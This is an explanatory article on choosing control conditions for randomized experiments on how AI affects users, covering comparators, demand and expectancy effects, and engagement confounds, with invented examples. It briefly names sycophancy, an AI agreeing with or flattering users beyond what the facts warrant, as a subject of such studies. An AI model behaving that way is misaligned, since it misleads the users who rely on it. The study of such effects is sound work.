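# Choosing control conditions for randomized experiments on AI's effects on users

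## What a control condition measures

In a randomized experiment on how AI affects its users, researchers randomly assign some participants to use an AI system and others to do something else, which is called the control condition. They then compare the groups on an outcome, such as an opinion, a mood or a score on a task. Researchers have used this method to study whether chatbots change political opinions, whether companion apps ease loneliness and whether AI assistants speed up work. They have also used it to study sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant.

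Five kinds of control cover most of these studies. In a no-interaction control, participants answer the same questions as everyone else but have no conversation or substitute task. In an off-topic chat, they talk with an AI about something unrelated to the outcome. In a static text control, they read a fixed text and cannot reply. In a human-partner control, they talk with a person, and in an alternative-AI control, they talk about the same topic with an AI that behaves differently. The choice of control can determine whether a study reports a large effect, a small one or an effect in the opposite direction, even when the AI and its users behave the same way.

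### Potential outcomes and the estimand

Suppose that Ruth, a participant in an experiment, spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the city centre. Afterwards she rates the charge at 64 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). To know whether the conversation changed her view, researchers would also need the rating she would have given at that same moment without it. Statisticians call these two ratings potential outcomes and write them Y(AI) and Y(control). The effect of the conversation on Ruth is Y(AI) minus Y(control), which nobody can compute because only one of the two ratings can be observed. A rating taken before the conversation can't replace Y(control), because Ruth might have gone from 55 to 60 anyway, just from answering the question twice and thinking it over in between.

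Random assignment gets round this for groups, though not for Ruth. If a coin decides who talks with the chatbot, then people's earlier views, patience and politics have no influence on which group they land in. In a large sample the two groups will have nearly the same average for every potential outcome, including the ones that the researchers never see. The average rating in the control group can therefore stand in for the average that the chatbot group would have given without the chatbot. The researchers subtract one average from the other, and the result estimates

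E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(control)]

where E stands for the average over the whole population of interest. This quantity is the estimand, the exact thing that the experiment sets out to measure. The difference in any one sample will miss it by some amount of chance error, which shrinks as the groups grow, and dropout can push it further off if more people leave one group than the other.

The second term of that formula, Y(control), depends on what the control group does. Ruth has one potential rating after doing nothing, another after chatting about holidays, another after reading a leaflet, and another after arguing with a neighbour, and these may all differ. Each control therefore gives a different estimand, and "the effect of AI on opinions" is incomplete without a stated comparison. People tend to define the first term with care (which model, what instructions, how many minutes) and treat the second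 as a formality. Randomization makes the people in the two groups alike, but it doesn't ensure that the control group's activity is the right comparison for the chatbot.

Clinical researchers take the same view of psychotherapy. In *The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) define a trial's effect as the effect in the experimental arm minus the effect in the control arm, and conclude that the result depends as much on the control as on the treatment. Freedland, King and colleagues (2019), writing as an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health, agree in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*. They say it is a mistake to think that a trial can show how effective an intervention is in absolute terms, regardless of the comparison.

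### The parts of a conversation

A conversation with a chatbot about a policy is a bundled treatment, meaning that it has several parts delivered together. Ruth's conversation took ten minutes, and she spent most of that time thinking about the congestion charge. She typed out her own view, which may have strengthened it or shown her a flaw in it. The chatbot gave her new facts and tailored them to her situation once she mentioned that she commutes by car. She had something like company. She believed throughout that she was talking to an AI, and the AI took a side. Any of these could change her rating, and someone who asks about "the effect of AI" probably has only a few of them in mind.

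The table shows which parts of Ruth's conversation each control shares, assuming the alternative AI is a neutral chatbot. "Yes" means both groups get the part, so any simple effect it has cancels out when the researchers subtract the control group's results from the treatment group's. "No" means the measured effect includes the effect of that part.

| Part of the AI conversation | No interaction | Off-topic chat | Static text | Human partner | Alternative AI (neutral) |
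|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No | Yes, if equally long | Yes, if equally long | Yes, if equally long | Yes, if equally long |
| Attention to the policy | Only from the survey questions | Only from the survey questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Putting one's view into words | No | Not on the policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information about the policy | No | No | Yes, if the facts match | As much as the partner knows | Mostly |
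| Tailoring to the person | No | Not on the policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Social contact | No | Yes | No | Yes, with a human | Yes |
| Belief that the partner is an AI | No | Yes | Only belief in an AI author, if the label names one | No, unless misled | Yes |
| The AI's stance | No | No | Yes, if the text argues the same side | Only if the partner argues the same side | No |

A comparison with no interaction measures nearly the whole bundle, but comparing with a neutral AI removes nearly everything except the stance. The entry reads "mostly" because changing an AI's stance also changes the information it gives. A chatbot that argues for the charge will bring up cleaner air and say little about the cost to commuters, while a neutral one will mention both.

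Each conditional "yes" describes what a researcher could arrange, and only measurement within the study can establish whether it happened. A leaflet that people finish in one minute does not match a ten-minute conversation on time, even if its arguments are similar. A cooperative stranger who knows nothing about transport policy does not match a chatbot on information.

### A worked example

This example is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. A very large experiment randomly assigns people to six conditions, and everyone then rates the congestion charge.

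| Condition | Mean rating | Persuasive AI minus this condition |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 50 | 10 |
| Off-topic chat | 51 | 9 |
| Static text | 55 | 5 |
| Neutral AI | 56 | 4 |
| Human partner | 57 | 3 |
| Persuasive AI | 60 | – |

The persuasive chatbot and the ratings that follow it are the same in every row, but the effect of the AI is 10, 9, 5, 4 or 3 points depending on the control condition. All five are correct. The effect is 10 points when people would otherwise have done nothing, and 3 when the chatbot replaces a human canvasser. If the human canvassers had been persuasive enough to bring the average to 62, the effect relative to them would have been −2, and it would have been accurate to report that AI lowers support for the charge relative to human conversation.

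The choice of control also changes how many participants a study needs. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of 20 points. Dividing the differences by 20 gives standardized effects of 0.5 for the 10-point difference against no interaction and 0.15 for the 3-point difference against a human partner. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 63 people per group. Detecting the 3-point difference takes about 700 per group. Mohr and colleagues describe this as a built-in tradeoff. A control that rules out more rival explanations usually leaves a smaller difference to find, so the study needs a bigger sample.

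Effects add up along a chain of conditions. The AI's advantage over nothing equals its advantage over off-topic chat plus the advantage of off-topic chat over nothing, or 10 = 9 + 1. The steps from persuasive AI to neutral AI (4), to static text (1), to off-topic chat (4), and to nothing (1) also total 10. The sums are exact when all the averages are for the same population and outcome, because each middle condition is added once and subtracted once. They may not hold if the 9 comes from one study and the 1 from another with different participants and a differently worded question. Freedland and colleagues likewise warn that the indirect comparisons in network meta-analyses, which connect treatments that no trial has compared directly, are more open to bias than head-to-head trials.

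Each link in the chain doesn't reliably measure the contribution of one part, such as 4 points for stance or 1 for conversation, partly because neighbouring conditions rarely differ in only one part. Moving from the off-topic chat to the text adds information about the policy, but it also removes the social contact and the belief that one is talking with an AI.

Even with perfectly clean conditions, the separate effects of the parts may not sum to their combined effect, because parts can interact. Suppose the text makes exactly the same case for the charge as the persuasive chatbot, and only getting that case and having a conversation affect the result. With neither, the average is 50. Conversation alone gives 51, the case alone gives 55, and both together give 60. If we measure each part by how much the average falls without it, the conversation appears to add 60 − 55 = 5 points and the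 case 60 − 51 = 9. Those sum to 14, but the two together add only 10. If we instead measure each part by how much it adds on its own, the conversation adds 1 point and the case adds 5, which sum to only 6.

The remaining 4 points (60 − 55 − 51 + 50) come from combining the conversation with the case. Perhaps the argument works better when the chatbot can use it to answer Ruth's particular worry about her commute. The difference 60 − 55 is still useful because it measures how much a conversation adds for people who would get the case anyway. It does not give the share of the total effect due to conversation, because with an interaction like this there is no single such share. A study that ran only the chatbot and text conditions could not detect the interaction.

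### How clinical trials choose a comparator

Drug trials usually solve this problem well with an inert pill that looks like the real one, but nobody has found a way to make an inert conversation. Neither patients nor staff know who has which pill, so both groups get the same procedure and attention and have the same hopes. As *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* explains, the difference between the groups then isolates the effect of the chemical.

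In *Recommendations for the development, implementation, and reporting of control interventions*, Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Vase and colleagues (2023) recommend that a control copy as many components of the treatment as possible, apart from those whose effect the trial is meant to study. Their guideline covers physical, psychological and self-management therapies and draws on a three-round survey of experts. The features to match include the number and length of sessions, the themes of conversation and the therapist's small talk. Such matching is easier for AI researchers than for therapy researchers, because they can change one instruction to a model and leave the rest of the set-up alone, which isn't possible with a therapist.

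Freedland and colleagues convened a panel in 2017 because investigators and reviewers kept disagreeing about comparators, the panel's general word for control conditions. Its members agreed unanimously that a comparator's fit with the trial's main question matters most. They advise researchers to state the question, find the comparator that answers it most clearly, and only then deal with obstacles such as ethics or money. If an obstacle rules out that comparator and no substitute would answer the same question, the panel advises rethinking the study, because using whatever comparator is feasible would mean testing something else.

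The panel sorts most questions into three kinds and suggests comparators for each. No treatment or a waiting list can show whether an intervention works at all. Usual care, an established therapy, or the same therapy through another channel, such as a human instead of a computer, can show how well it works against a realistic alternative. Controls that match the amount of attention, placebos, and versions of the intervention with one component missing can help show how or why it works. A comparator that suits one of these questions is unlikely to suit the others. Sometimes only one comparator fits the question. At least fifteen trials have tested whether the eye movements matter in a therapy called Eye Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing, and all of them compared the therapy with and without eye movements.

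The scheme also fits Ruth's case fairly well. A regulator who wants to know whether a persuasive chatbot shifts opinion at all needs the no-interaction control. A campaign deciding how to spend its budget needs the leaflet or the canvasser as the control, since the chatbot would replace those. A scientist who suspects that the chatbot's stance causes the shift needs the neutral AI.

The two guidelines differ on how to treat differences such as time, mostly because they address different questions. Freedland and colleagues imagine comparing an established therapy of six sessions with a newer one of ten. Critics would say that the amount of contact confounds the comparison. The panel answers that the amount of contact is integral to each therapy, and that stretching the shorter one to ten sessions would leave unanswered which therapy does better in practice. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues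 would match the number of sessions unless the trial was about that number, but they limit their advice to trials of mechanism and trials of efficacy under controlled conditions. The extra nine minutes that people spend with a chatbot are part of what the campaign is paying for, but for the scientist studying tailoring they are an engagement confound, a difference in time or effort that could explain the result.

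Matching can also fail because the control is an intervention of its own. Freedland and colleagues describe a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for recurrent depression. To find out how much of the benefit came from nonspecific factors such as attention, the investigators gave the control group the same number of sessions of education about depression. But those sessions were 30 minutes shorter and differed in content and format, and 73% of the control group completed at least twelve of the sixteen, against 87% of the therapy group. The panel judged the control to be a different intervention rather than the therapy without its special ingredients. If the treatment is a conversation about the congestion charge, a control conversation about holidays deserves the same suspicion, because it has its own content and perhaps its own effect on mood.

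Many reviews sort controls into passive and active. Passive controls give people nothing or minimal routine care, while active controls give them something to do. Goldberg, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials*, find this split too coarse for trials of health apps and propose eleven types instead. Under the two-way split, an app for making lists and a frontline psychotherapy both count as active. In the invented example, no interaction is the only passive control, and the four active controls give effects ranging from 9 points down to 3, so knowing only that a study used an active control gives little reassurance.

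Goldberg and colleagues also grade how demanding each comparison is, from Class V for no treatment to Class I for a matched rival app or a frontline therapy. Designs that add or remove one component are also Class I, but that grade applies only to the component, not to the whole intervention. Similarly, a neutral-AI control can give strong evidence about what a persuasive stance adds, but it does not show whether talking with either AI changes opinions.

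### The freedom to pick a weak comparator

The weakness of letting a study's purpose determine its comparator is that whoever chooses the purpose also chooses the comparator. Cuijpers and Cristea (2015) made this point satirically in *How to prove that your therapy is effective*, a mock guideline for developers whose therapy does not work. Among other tricks, they recommend using small samples and waiting-list control groups, and advise against comparison with existing treatments.

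Trials of psychological treatments for depression have tended to show the largest effects against waiting lists or usual care, moderate effects against no treatment or a placebo, and the smallest against active controls, according to a review by Mohr and others summarized in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) also see considerable evidence that waiting lists inflate effects.

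Freedland and colleagues offer a partial answer. They want investigators to disclose which comparators they considered and why they rejected them, and they want reviewers who dislike a comparator to ask whether they actually object to the research question. That helps, but it depends heavily on candour. Other frameworks limit the choice itself. Mohr and colleagues would accept weak controls in early trials, where a false negative can end work on a useful treatment, and demand stricter ones in later trials, where a false positive can put a useless treatment into practice. In 2017 Gold, Enck and colleagues, in *Control conditions for randomised trials of behavioural interventions in psychiatry*, proposed a decision framework that also weighs the risk to patients. As *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* describes it, high-risk studies should use waiting lists or usual care, because larger differences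 can be detected with fewer patients, while low-risk studies can use active comparators. By that standard, researchers studying a ten-minute chat about a congestion charge have little justification for relying on a no-interaction control alone, unless they want to measure the combined effect of everything in the interaction.

AI researchers can be tempted to choose a weak or a demanding control, depending on what they want to show. A weak control makes the AI's measured effect larger, whether that effect is good or bad. Comparison with no conversation therefore suits both the maker of a companion app and a critic who wants to show that chatbots are dangerously persuasive. A developer who wants to play down that danger would do better to choose a skilled human persuader as the control. A demanding comparator is therefore not necessarily more honest than an easy one. A 10-point effect against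 no conversation is a valid finding, but it doesn't measure the effect of the AI's stance, or of AI as opposed to people.

Freedland and colleagues are wary of running several controls at once because extra groups cost money, expose more people to the experiment and can produce patterns that are hard to interpret. The first two concerns matter less for a short online study than for a clinical trial, but the third remains. Using several controls also gives researchers an opportunity to put the largest of several effects in the abstract. Naming the main comparison before collecting data removes most of that opportunity. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, which presents consensus recommendations for stroke rehabilitation trials, recommends that researchers describe the planned control in the protocol, then report the control participants actually received and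 how far it departed from the plan. This practice would suit AI studies just as well.

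## What participants guess and expect

Two grots can each receive the condition the protocol specified and still differ in what they think is happening. Suppose Omar, who has been lonely since moving to a new city, joins a study and reads that he will spend fifteen minutes with "a supportive companion", which is a chatbot. He rates his loneliness at 60 out of 100 before the chat and 50 after it. People in the control condition talk about films with what their instructions call just "a chatbot", and their ratings barely change. The companion's replies may have comforted Omar. But he may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and gone along with it, or felt better because he expected the chat to help.

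### Demand effects and expectancy effects

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described asking some acquaintances for a favour and then telling them it was five push-ups. They tended to ask "Why?" Others agreed to take part in a brief experiment, and when told it meant five push-ups, they asked "Where?" In pilot work, people kept adding up rows of random digits for hours, and in one case the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Orne admitted that these were informal trials with three or four people in a group. Orne thought participants want to be "good subjects" who help the experiment succeed, so they look for its purpose. He called the cues that convey the hypothesis to them demand characteristics. The recruitment notice can be such a cue, and so can the procedure, because anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment,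 as Omar does, can tell that somebody expects a change.

A demand effect is a change in what participants report or do that comes from guessing what the study is about and responding to the guess. Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, defines it as a change in behaviour due to cues about what behaviour is appropriate, and notes that the response can be social or purely cognitive. Omar might want to please the researchers, or he might just be trying to make sense of an odd task.

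An expectancy effect is a real change in feeling or performance caused by believing that one is getting something that works. It is the main component of what medical researchers call the placebo effect. They distinguish the placebo effect from the placebo response, which includes every change in people after a sham treatment. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a 2026 review protocol by Druart, Faria and colleagues, applies the same distinction to chatbots. If Omar's companion were a sham, part of his 10-point drop might still have happened because his evening was improving anyway. That part would belong to the placebo response but not the placebo effect, because belief would not have caused it.

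A demand effect changes what Omar reports, while an expectancy effect changes what happens to him. One way to tell them apart is to ask what he would have written if he were certain that no researcher would read it. If he would have written 60, the drop is a demand effect. If he would have written 50, but would have written 60 after the same conversation with a plainly labelled chatbot, the drop is an expectancy effect.

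The test is harder to apply in practice because Omar can't measure his loneliness directly. Having just heard that he was getting support, he may sincerely classify a mixed feeling as "less lonely". He then isn't misreporting anything, although the cue came from the study. Orne also thought that people play the good subject largely without being aware of it. The distinction is still worth keeping because a demand effect should disappear once Omar has left the study, while an expectancy effect should appear wherever people meet a chatbot with the same description.

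Because of that difference, the expectancy effect is an error only for some research questions. People who download a companion app will have read the word "supportive" in the app store, so a regulator who wants to know what the app does to them should leave the expectancy effect in. A researcher who wants to know whether the chatbot's replies are comforting should remove it. Both should remove the demand effect.

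### Why random assignment leaves both in place

Random assignment balances how eager to please people are, but it can't balance their guesses, because the guesses come from the condition. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, write this out for demand effects, and the same sum works for expectancy:

measured effect = true effect + D(AI) − D(control)

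D is how much participants' guesses shift the outcome, on average, in each condition. If the two shifts are equal, they cancel, and the comparison is sound even though both averages are wrong. Suppose the companion's replies really reduce loneliness by 3 points more than the film chat does. If guessing lowers the ratings by another 5 points in Omar's group and by 1 point in the control group, the measured difference will be 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 points.

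De Quidt and colleagues also show how demand can create an effect where there is none. Their example is a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of $10 to give to another. Suppose that, without demand, people would always give $4, whether or not the recipient knew about the choice. When the recipient knows, participants infer that the researchers want generosity and give $5. When the recipient doesn't know, they infer that the researchers want selfishness and give nothing. The experiment then finds a $5 effect of the recipient's knowledge that is entirely due to demand.

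This is why Zizzo thinks demand effects are usually a problem only when they push participants in the direction the hypothesis predicts. If Omar's group had decided that the study was about typing speed, their guesses would have done little harm.

Orne also ran an experiment in which the conditions differed almost only in their apparent purpose. Everyone sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, as in the sensory deprivation studies of the time. The ten people in the control group were told they were controls for such a study and had no button. Nobody was deprived of anything, but the groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures. Six of these differences were significant at the lenient 10% level, and a combined test gave p = 0.001. The study was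 small and doesn't show whether people acted disturbed or became uneasy because they had been given a panic button. But it does show that telling people they are in the control group can itself be a treatment.

### The case for equal expectations

It follows that keeping the control group busy isn't enough. Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013), in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, made this argument about psychological interventions in general, including those for mental health and education. Its steps are roughly these:

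1. To credit an improvement to an intervention's content, researchers need a control group that would improve just as much from everything else.
2. Expecting to improve is part of that "everything else", because it can produce improvement without any help from the content.
3. People in an active control can see what they are doing and form their own view of what it ought to improve.
4. So the treated group may expect more improvement than the control group does, even when both are equally busy.

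They conclude that an active control is insufficient unless both groups expect the same improvement. The expectations have to match on the outcome being measured. Omar's control group might fully expect to enjoy talking about films, but that would not balance his hope of feeling less lonely. Simons said in a University of Illinois news release that nobody should change a school curriculum or sell brain-training games to the elderly if the benefits come only from expecting them.

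The logic is hard to fault, and the better objections are about when it applies. First, expectations have to affect the particular outcome being studied, which needs to be tested and seems to vary a good deal between outcomes. Second, the treatment itself can raise expectations. If Omar finds the companion perceptive after five minutes, he will start to hope that it can help. Comparing the companion with a control that raises equal hopes would remove part of the treatment's own effect. It therefore makes sense to match only the expectations that come from the study's instructions, which researchers can measure before the first message. Matching expectations also wouldn't answer the regulator's question, because there the label is part of the product.

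It may also be impossible in practice to build a conversation that people believe in just as much but that lacks the helpful ingredient. Boot and colleagues suggest measuring expectations and trying other designs where matching fails. That is a fair answer, but it means many studies will have to report an imbalance in expectations instead of removing it.

### Experiments with no AI in them

The most direct way to see the effect of believing that an AI is helping is to remove the AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people online to unscramble words and falsely told some of them that an adaptive system would adjust the difficulty to help them perform. The first experiment kept 255 of 369 recruits for analysis. One group was told that the system would respond to their errors, a second that an AI would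 read their stress from a webcam, and a third that they would have no assistance.

The error-based description raised people's expectations, and they still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam description had no clear effect on either. Accuracy hardly differed, at 71% with the error-based description, 68% with the webcam description and 71% with no assistance. In the second experiment, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam description and another 40 without it. They expected to solve 24 with the AI and 21 alone. They solved 61% both times, but still believed afterwards that they had done better with the AI.

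So a study that compared an AI tool with no tool, and relied on users' own ratings, could have reported a benefit from software that did nothing. We can't tell from the experiments whether those ratings reflect demand effects or sincere mistakes, but the results do show that unequal expectations don't necessarily improve performance. Kosch and colleagues point out that participants who expected more from the AI also gained more when told they were using it (a correlation of 0.28 in the second experiment), but the experiments didn't randomize how much participants expected. For instance, people who did the AI round second had already practiced, which might have led them both to expect more and to do better.

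*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) did find a very small change in performance. In the laboratory, 64 people wearing electrodes identified briefly flashed letters, once with a sham AI supposedly active and once with it inactive. Among those who did the task properly, responses took 604 milliseconds with the sham AI on and 611 with it off, and accuracy was 90.1% and 89.4% respectively. Since people were both faster and more accurate, they weren't just trading accuracy for speed. Practice had a larger effect, making responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

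Half of the participants read that the AI had worsened performance and increased stress in earlier users, but they still expected it to help. Kloft and colleagues repeated this part online with 90 people and made some of them pass a comprehension test on the negative description. Those people no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster. Describing the AI negatively may therefore not be enough to equalize expectations.

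It's less clear that belief caused the faster responses. Of the 64 participants, 27 said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, 27 had some suspicion and 10 didn't believe in it at all, yet the effect didn't depend on their answer. If expectancy had caused the effect, the sceptics should have gained less. This is weak evidence either way, because there were only ten sceptics and participants answered the question after learning of the trick.

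Both teams distinguish a placebo study, which compares a sham system with no system to measure the effect of belief, from a placebo-controlled study, which compares a working system with a sham to remove that effect from the comparison. Most evaluations of AI need the second kind, but it has been rare. Kosch and colleagues searched the computing literature and found 27 relevant papers, of which 4 used a placebo control.

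### When expectations change the conversation

In those experiments the task stayed the same whatever people believed, but a conversation changes with what the user believes. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes a 2023 experiment in which Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues had 300 people talk with a chatbot for 10 to 30 minutes and judge it as a mental health companion. Everyone used the same program, but one group was told that it had no motives, another that its makers had trained it to have empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. Most people in each group reported an experience that matched the description they had been given.

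Half of the participants talked to a chatbot running on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half talked to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program. The descriptions made a difference with GPT-3 but not with ELIZA. Pataranutaporn attributes this to a feedback loop. People who think the chatbot cares write to it more warmly and have a better conversation because the model replies warmly, while people who suspect it write coldly and get colder replies.

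If that is right, belief changed the treatment as well as the ratings, because people given different descriptions received different text. That would also make a pure demand effect less likely, since everyone who heard the same description had the same reason to please the researchers, whichever program they got. This inference is uncertain, because ELIZA is clumsy enough that people may have stopped believing it was empathetic.

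Even if Omar's "supportive companion" and the control group's "chatbot" were the same model with the same instructions, their replies would drift apart after a few exchanges, because users' expectations affect how they write to it. Adjusting the final ratings for expectations can't undo that. Researchers can at least keep the transcripts and compare the tone of the opening messages, which users write before the model can influence them.

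### How large demand effects are

Orne's examples suggest that demand could explain almost any result. More recent researchers have tried to measure its effect by telling participants what the study is supposed to show.

The method of de Quidt and colleagues is to push participants in both directions. Some hear that the researchers expect people to choose a higher value than they normally would, and others that they expect a lower one. On the assumption that these prompts are stronger than any hint already in the study, the answer people would have given without any demand lies somewhere between the two averages. Doing this in both the AI and the control condition gives bounds on the effect:

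- lowest possible effect = AI average when pushed down − control average when pushed up
- highest possible effect = AI average when pushed up − control average when pushed down

Suppose that Omar's group averages 48 when pushed towards low loneliness and 52 when pushed towards high, and that the control group averages 54 and 57. The companion's effect then lies between 48 − 57 = −9 and 52 − 54 = −2, so it reduces loneliness by at least 2 points.

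De Quidt and colleagues applied this to eleven standard tasks from economics with about 19,000 participants. When they told one group that it would "do us a favor" by choosing more and another that it would do so by choosing less, the gap between the groups ranged from about 0.25 standard deviations, for paid effort, to 1 standard deviation, for repaying trust in a trust game. When they only stated what they expected, the gap was about 0.1 to 0.3. In the journal version, de Quidt and colleagues (2018) give an average of 0.13 for these weaker prompts and conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest. Bounds from strong prompts are more certain to contain the true effect, but they are wide. Under the "favor" wording, the bounds on the effect of performance pay on effort were 0.25 and 1.35 standard deviations.

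Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less cause for concern. They repeated five political science experiments with over 12,000 people and told a random subset the hypothesis beforehand. Knowing the hypothesis should make the effects larger if participants want to help, but on average it didn't. Some effects did grow when they added a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the theory, by 14 percentage points in one experiment, but only among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants recruited through a survey company didn't respond to the bonus.

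They also considered a pessimistic case, assuming that every sign of extra helpfulness among people good at guessing hypotheses was real and due to demand. This would inflate an effect of 18 percentage points to about 21. Subtracting 3 points from each of forty effects in earlier survey experiments made two of them lose statistical significance. This is reassuring for large effects, but a bias of that size would account for all of a small one, such as the 3-point advantage of Ruth's chatbot over a human partner in the invented example.

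Later work has mostly agreed. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports no demand effects among 2,254 people who received explicit cues about the hypothesis, including in a design with an intervention whose aim was obvious. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them and that their likely impact is limited.

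### Does this carry over to live conversation?

Mummolo and Peterson's findings probably apply only in part to experiments on AI's effects on users. They chose surveys knowing that demand effects should be weak there. Each participant sees one condition, the treatment sits among unrelated questions, and no researcher is present to signal approval of the right answer. Many participants also pay little attention. A third of those who hadn't been told the hypothesis could pick it out of a list afterwards, and telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by only about 10 to 20 percentage points in most of the early tests.

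A chatbot study keeps some of this protection, since there is still no researcher in the room. But participants who spend fifteen minutes being comforted by a chatbot can guess the study's purpose fairly easily, and they have to pay attention to hold the conversation. De Quidt and colleagues found some evidence that attentive people respond more to demand. Participants may also want to be polite to the chatbot. A persuasive chatbot makes the expected answer even more obvious by arguing for it. Orne suspected that such blatant cues can backfire because people who notice them try so hard to be honest that they overcorrect, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

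The outcome being measured also matters. When researchers asked for a favour in the economic tasks, effort changed least and repayment of trust changed most. Trust games are quite different from companionship, but this pattern would fit with ratings of warmth and loneliness being easier to shift than scores on a work task. None of these studies tested a live conversation with an AI. Until one does, it seems reasonable to treat the survey results as reassuring about large effects on opinions, but not about a small drop in loneliness measured a minute after a friendly chat.

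### Remedies and their costs

Blinding, which means keeping participants from knowing which condition they are in, is the only remedy that addresses the source of guesses and expectations. It isn't possible when the control group reads a leaflet or does nothing, but it is feasible when both groups use a chatbot. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested MAIKE, a tutor that asks students Socratic questions about their essays, on 65 secondary-school students in Switzerland. The control chatbot had the same interface, language model, essay editor and two modes (Think and Write), but lacked MAIKE's components for diagnosing arguments and choosing questions. The researchers told both groups only that they would use "the chatbot", not that the study was comparing two versions, partly to keep expectations equal.

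This controls what students are told, but not what they infer once the conversation begins. Some may have found one of the chatbots cleverer, and because classmates got different versions, they could have discovered the comparison by looking at a neighbour's screen. As with the neutral AI in Ruth's case, the comparison can't show whether either chatbot is better than no chatbot, and 65 students are too few to detect a modest difference between two good tutors. Favero and colleagues rightly warn against treating a non-significant result as proof that the two are equivalent.

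Druart and colleagues suggest that an adequate control for a health chatbot may have to match the treatment's look, feel and interactivity, as well as time and attention. They warn that a dull control can inflate the measured benefit, while an engaging one, such as a friendly chat about another topic, may itself help participants and so hide the treatment's benefit. Their planned review will search for trials published since 2023, judge whether each trial's control adequately addressed placebo responses and placebo effects, and explore whether the type of control is associated with the direction of the result. They had not begun full screening when they published the protocol, so it is not yet known how common good controls are.

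Where blinding is impossible, researchers often use a cover story. Omar could describe the study as research on how people chat. Zizzo prefers non-deceptive obfuscation, which hides the purpose without lying. Participants will guess at a purpose anyway, so the aim is to keep their guesses unrelated to the hypothesis. Deception raises ethical problems and works less well once participants expect it. One of Orne's students had already concluded that "Psychologists always lie!", and a participant who thinks so will look for the real purpose. If Mummolo and Peterson are right, much of this effort is unnecessary in surveys. A cover story also doesn't address expectancy if the chatbot still introduces itself as a supportive companion.

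Researchers can measure expectations with one question, which Kosch and colleagues asked after people had read the description and before they started the puzzles. But asking Omar whether he expects to feel less lonely tells him what the study is about. Adjusting the results for his answer also gives up some of the protection of randomization, because people who expect more may differ in other ways. When the question comes at the end, participants don't want to spoil their data by admitting that they guessed the study's purpose, and researchers don't want to hear it. Orne called this a pact of ignorance. He advised starting with an open question about what the experiment was for and not accepting "I don't know" as an answer.

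Orne had a neater idea that AI researchers could easily borrow. Researchers show the materials to a separate group of people who don't receive the treatment, and ask them to answer as if they had. If people who never used the companion predict the same 10-point drop, demand or expectancy could explain Omar's result. This is only an approximation, since outsiders may also correctly predict a real effect, but it doesn't disturb the actual participants. Bounding gives firmer answers but needs more people, because each condition has to be split into at least two groups with opposite prompts.

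Researchers can also measure loneliness a week later, in a survey that seems unrelated to the experiment. This should remove most of the demand effect but leave any lasting expectancy effect in place. However, the survey will miss real benefits that fade within a week, and some participants will drop out before taking it. Hiding its connection to the experiment is also another deception that requires a debriefing.

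Measuring behaviour helps when the behaviour is hard to fake. In the sham-AI puzzles, people's ratings of themselves rose but their scores did not. Demand can affect behaviour too, though, as it did for the people who added digits for hours. Paying people for their choices may help less than economists hope, since De Quidt and colleagues found little evidence that real money made people less sensitive to demand. For loneliness, there may be no good behavioural measure. It would be useful to know whether Omar rings a friend that week, but he could feel much better without ringing anyone.

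Finally, researchers can include an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. If Omar's group also reports being happier with the temperature of the room, they are probably just giving kinder answers to every question. This check requires only one extra question, but it can't identify a participant who has worked out that the study is about loneliness and adjusts only that answer. Suitable outcomes are also harder to find than they seem, because a person who has really been cheered up may well mind the cold less.

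## Time, effort and dropout

Two groups can have the same expectations and still do very different amounts of work. If one participant types to a chatbot for ten minutes and a control participant skims a leaflet for one minute, the comparison can be confounded by differences in engagement, including time, effort, interest and number of messages.

Time, effort, interest and the number of messages usually rise together, but each suggests a different rival explanation. More time lets participants think about the issue, whatever the chatbot contributes. The effort of writing may lead them to find reasons for views they barely held before. If the conversation interests them, they read more carefully and may end up in a better mood. More messages give the chatbot more chances to find the one argument that matters to a particular participant. Matching two conditions on time doesn't match them on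 the other three.

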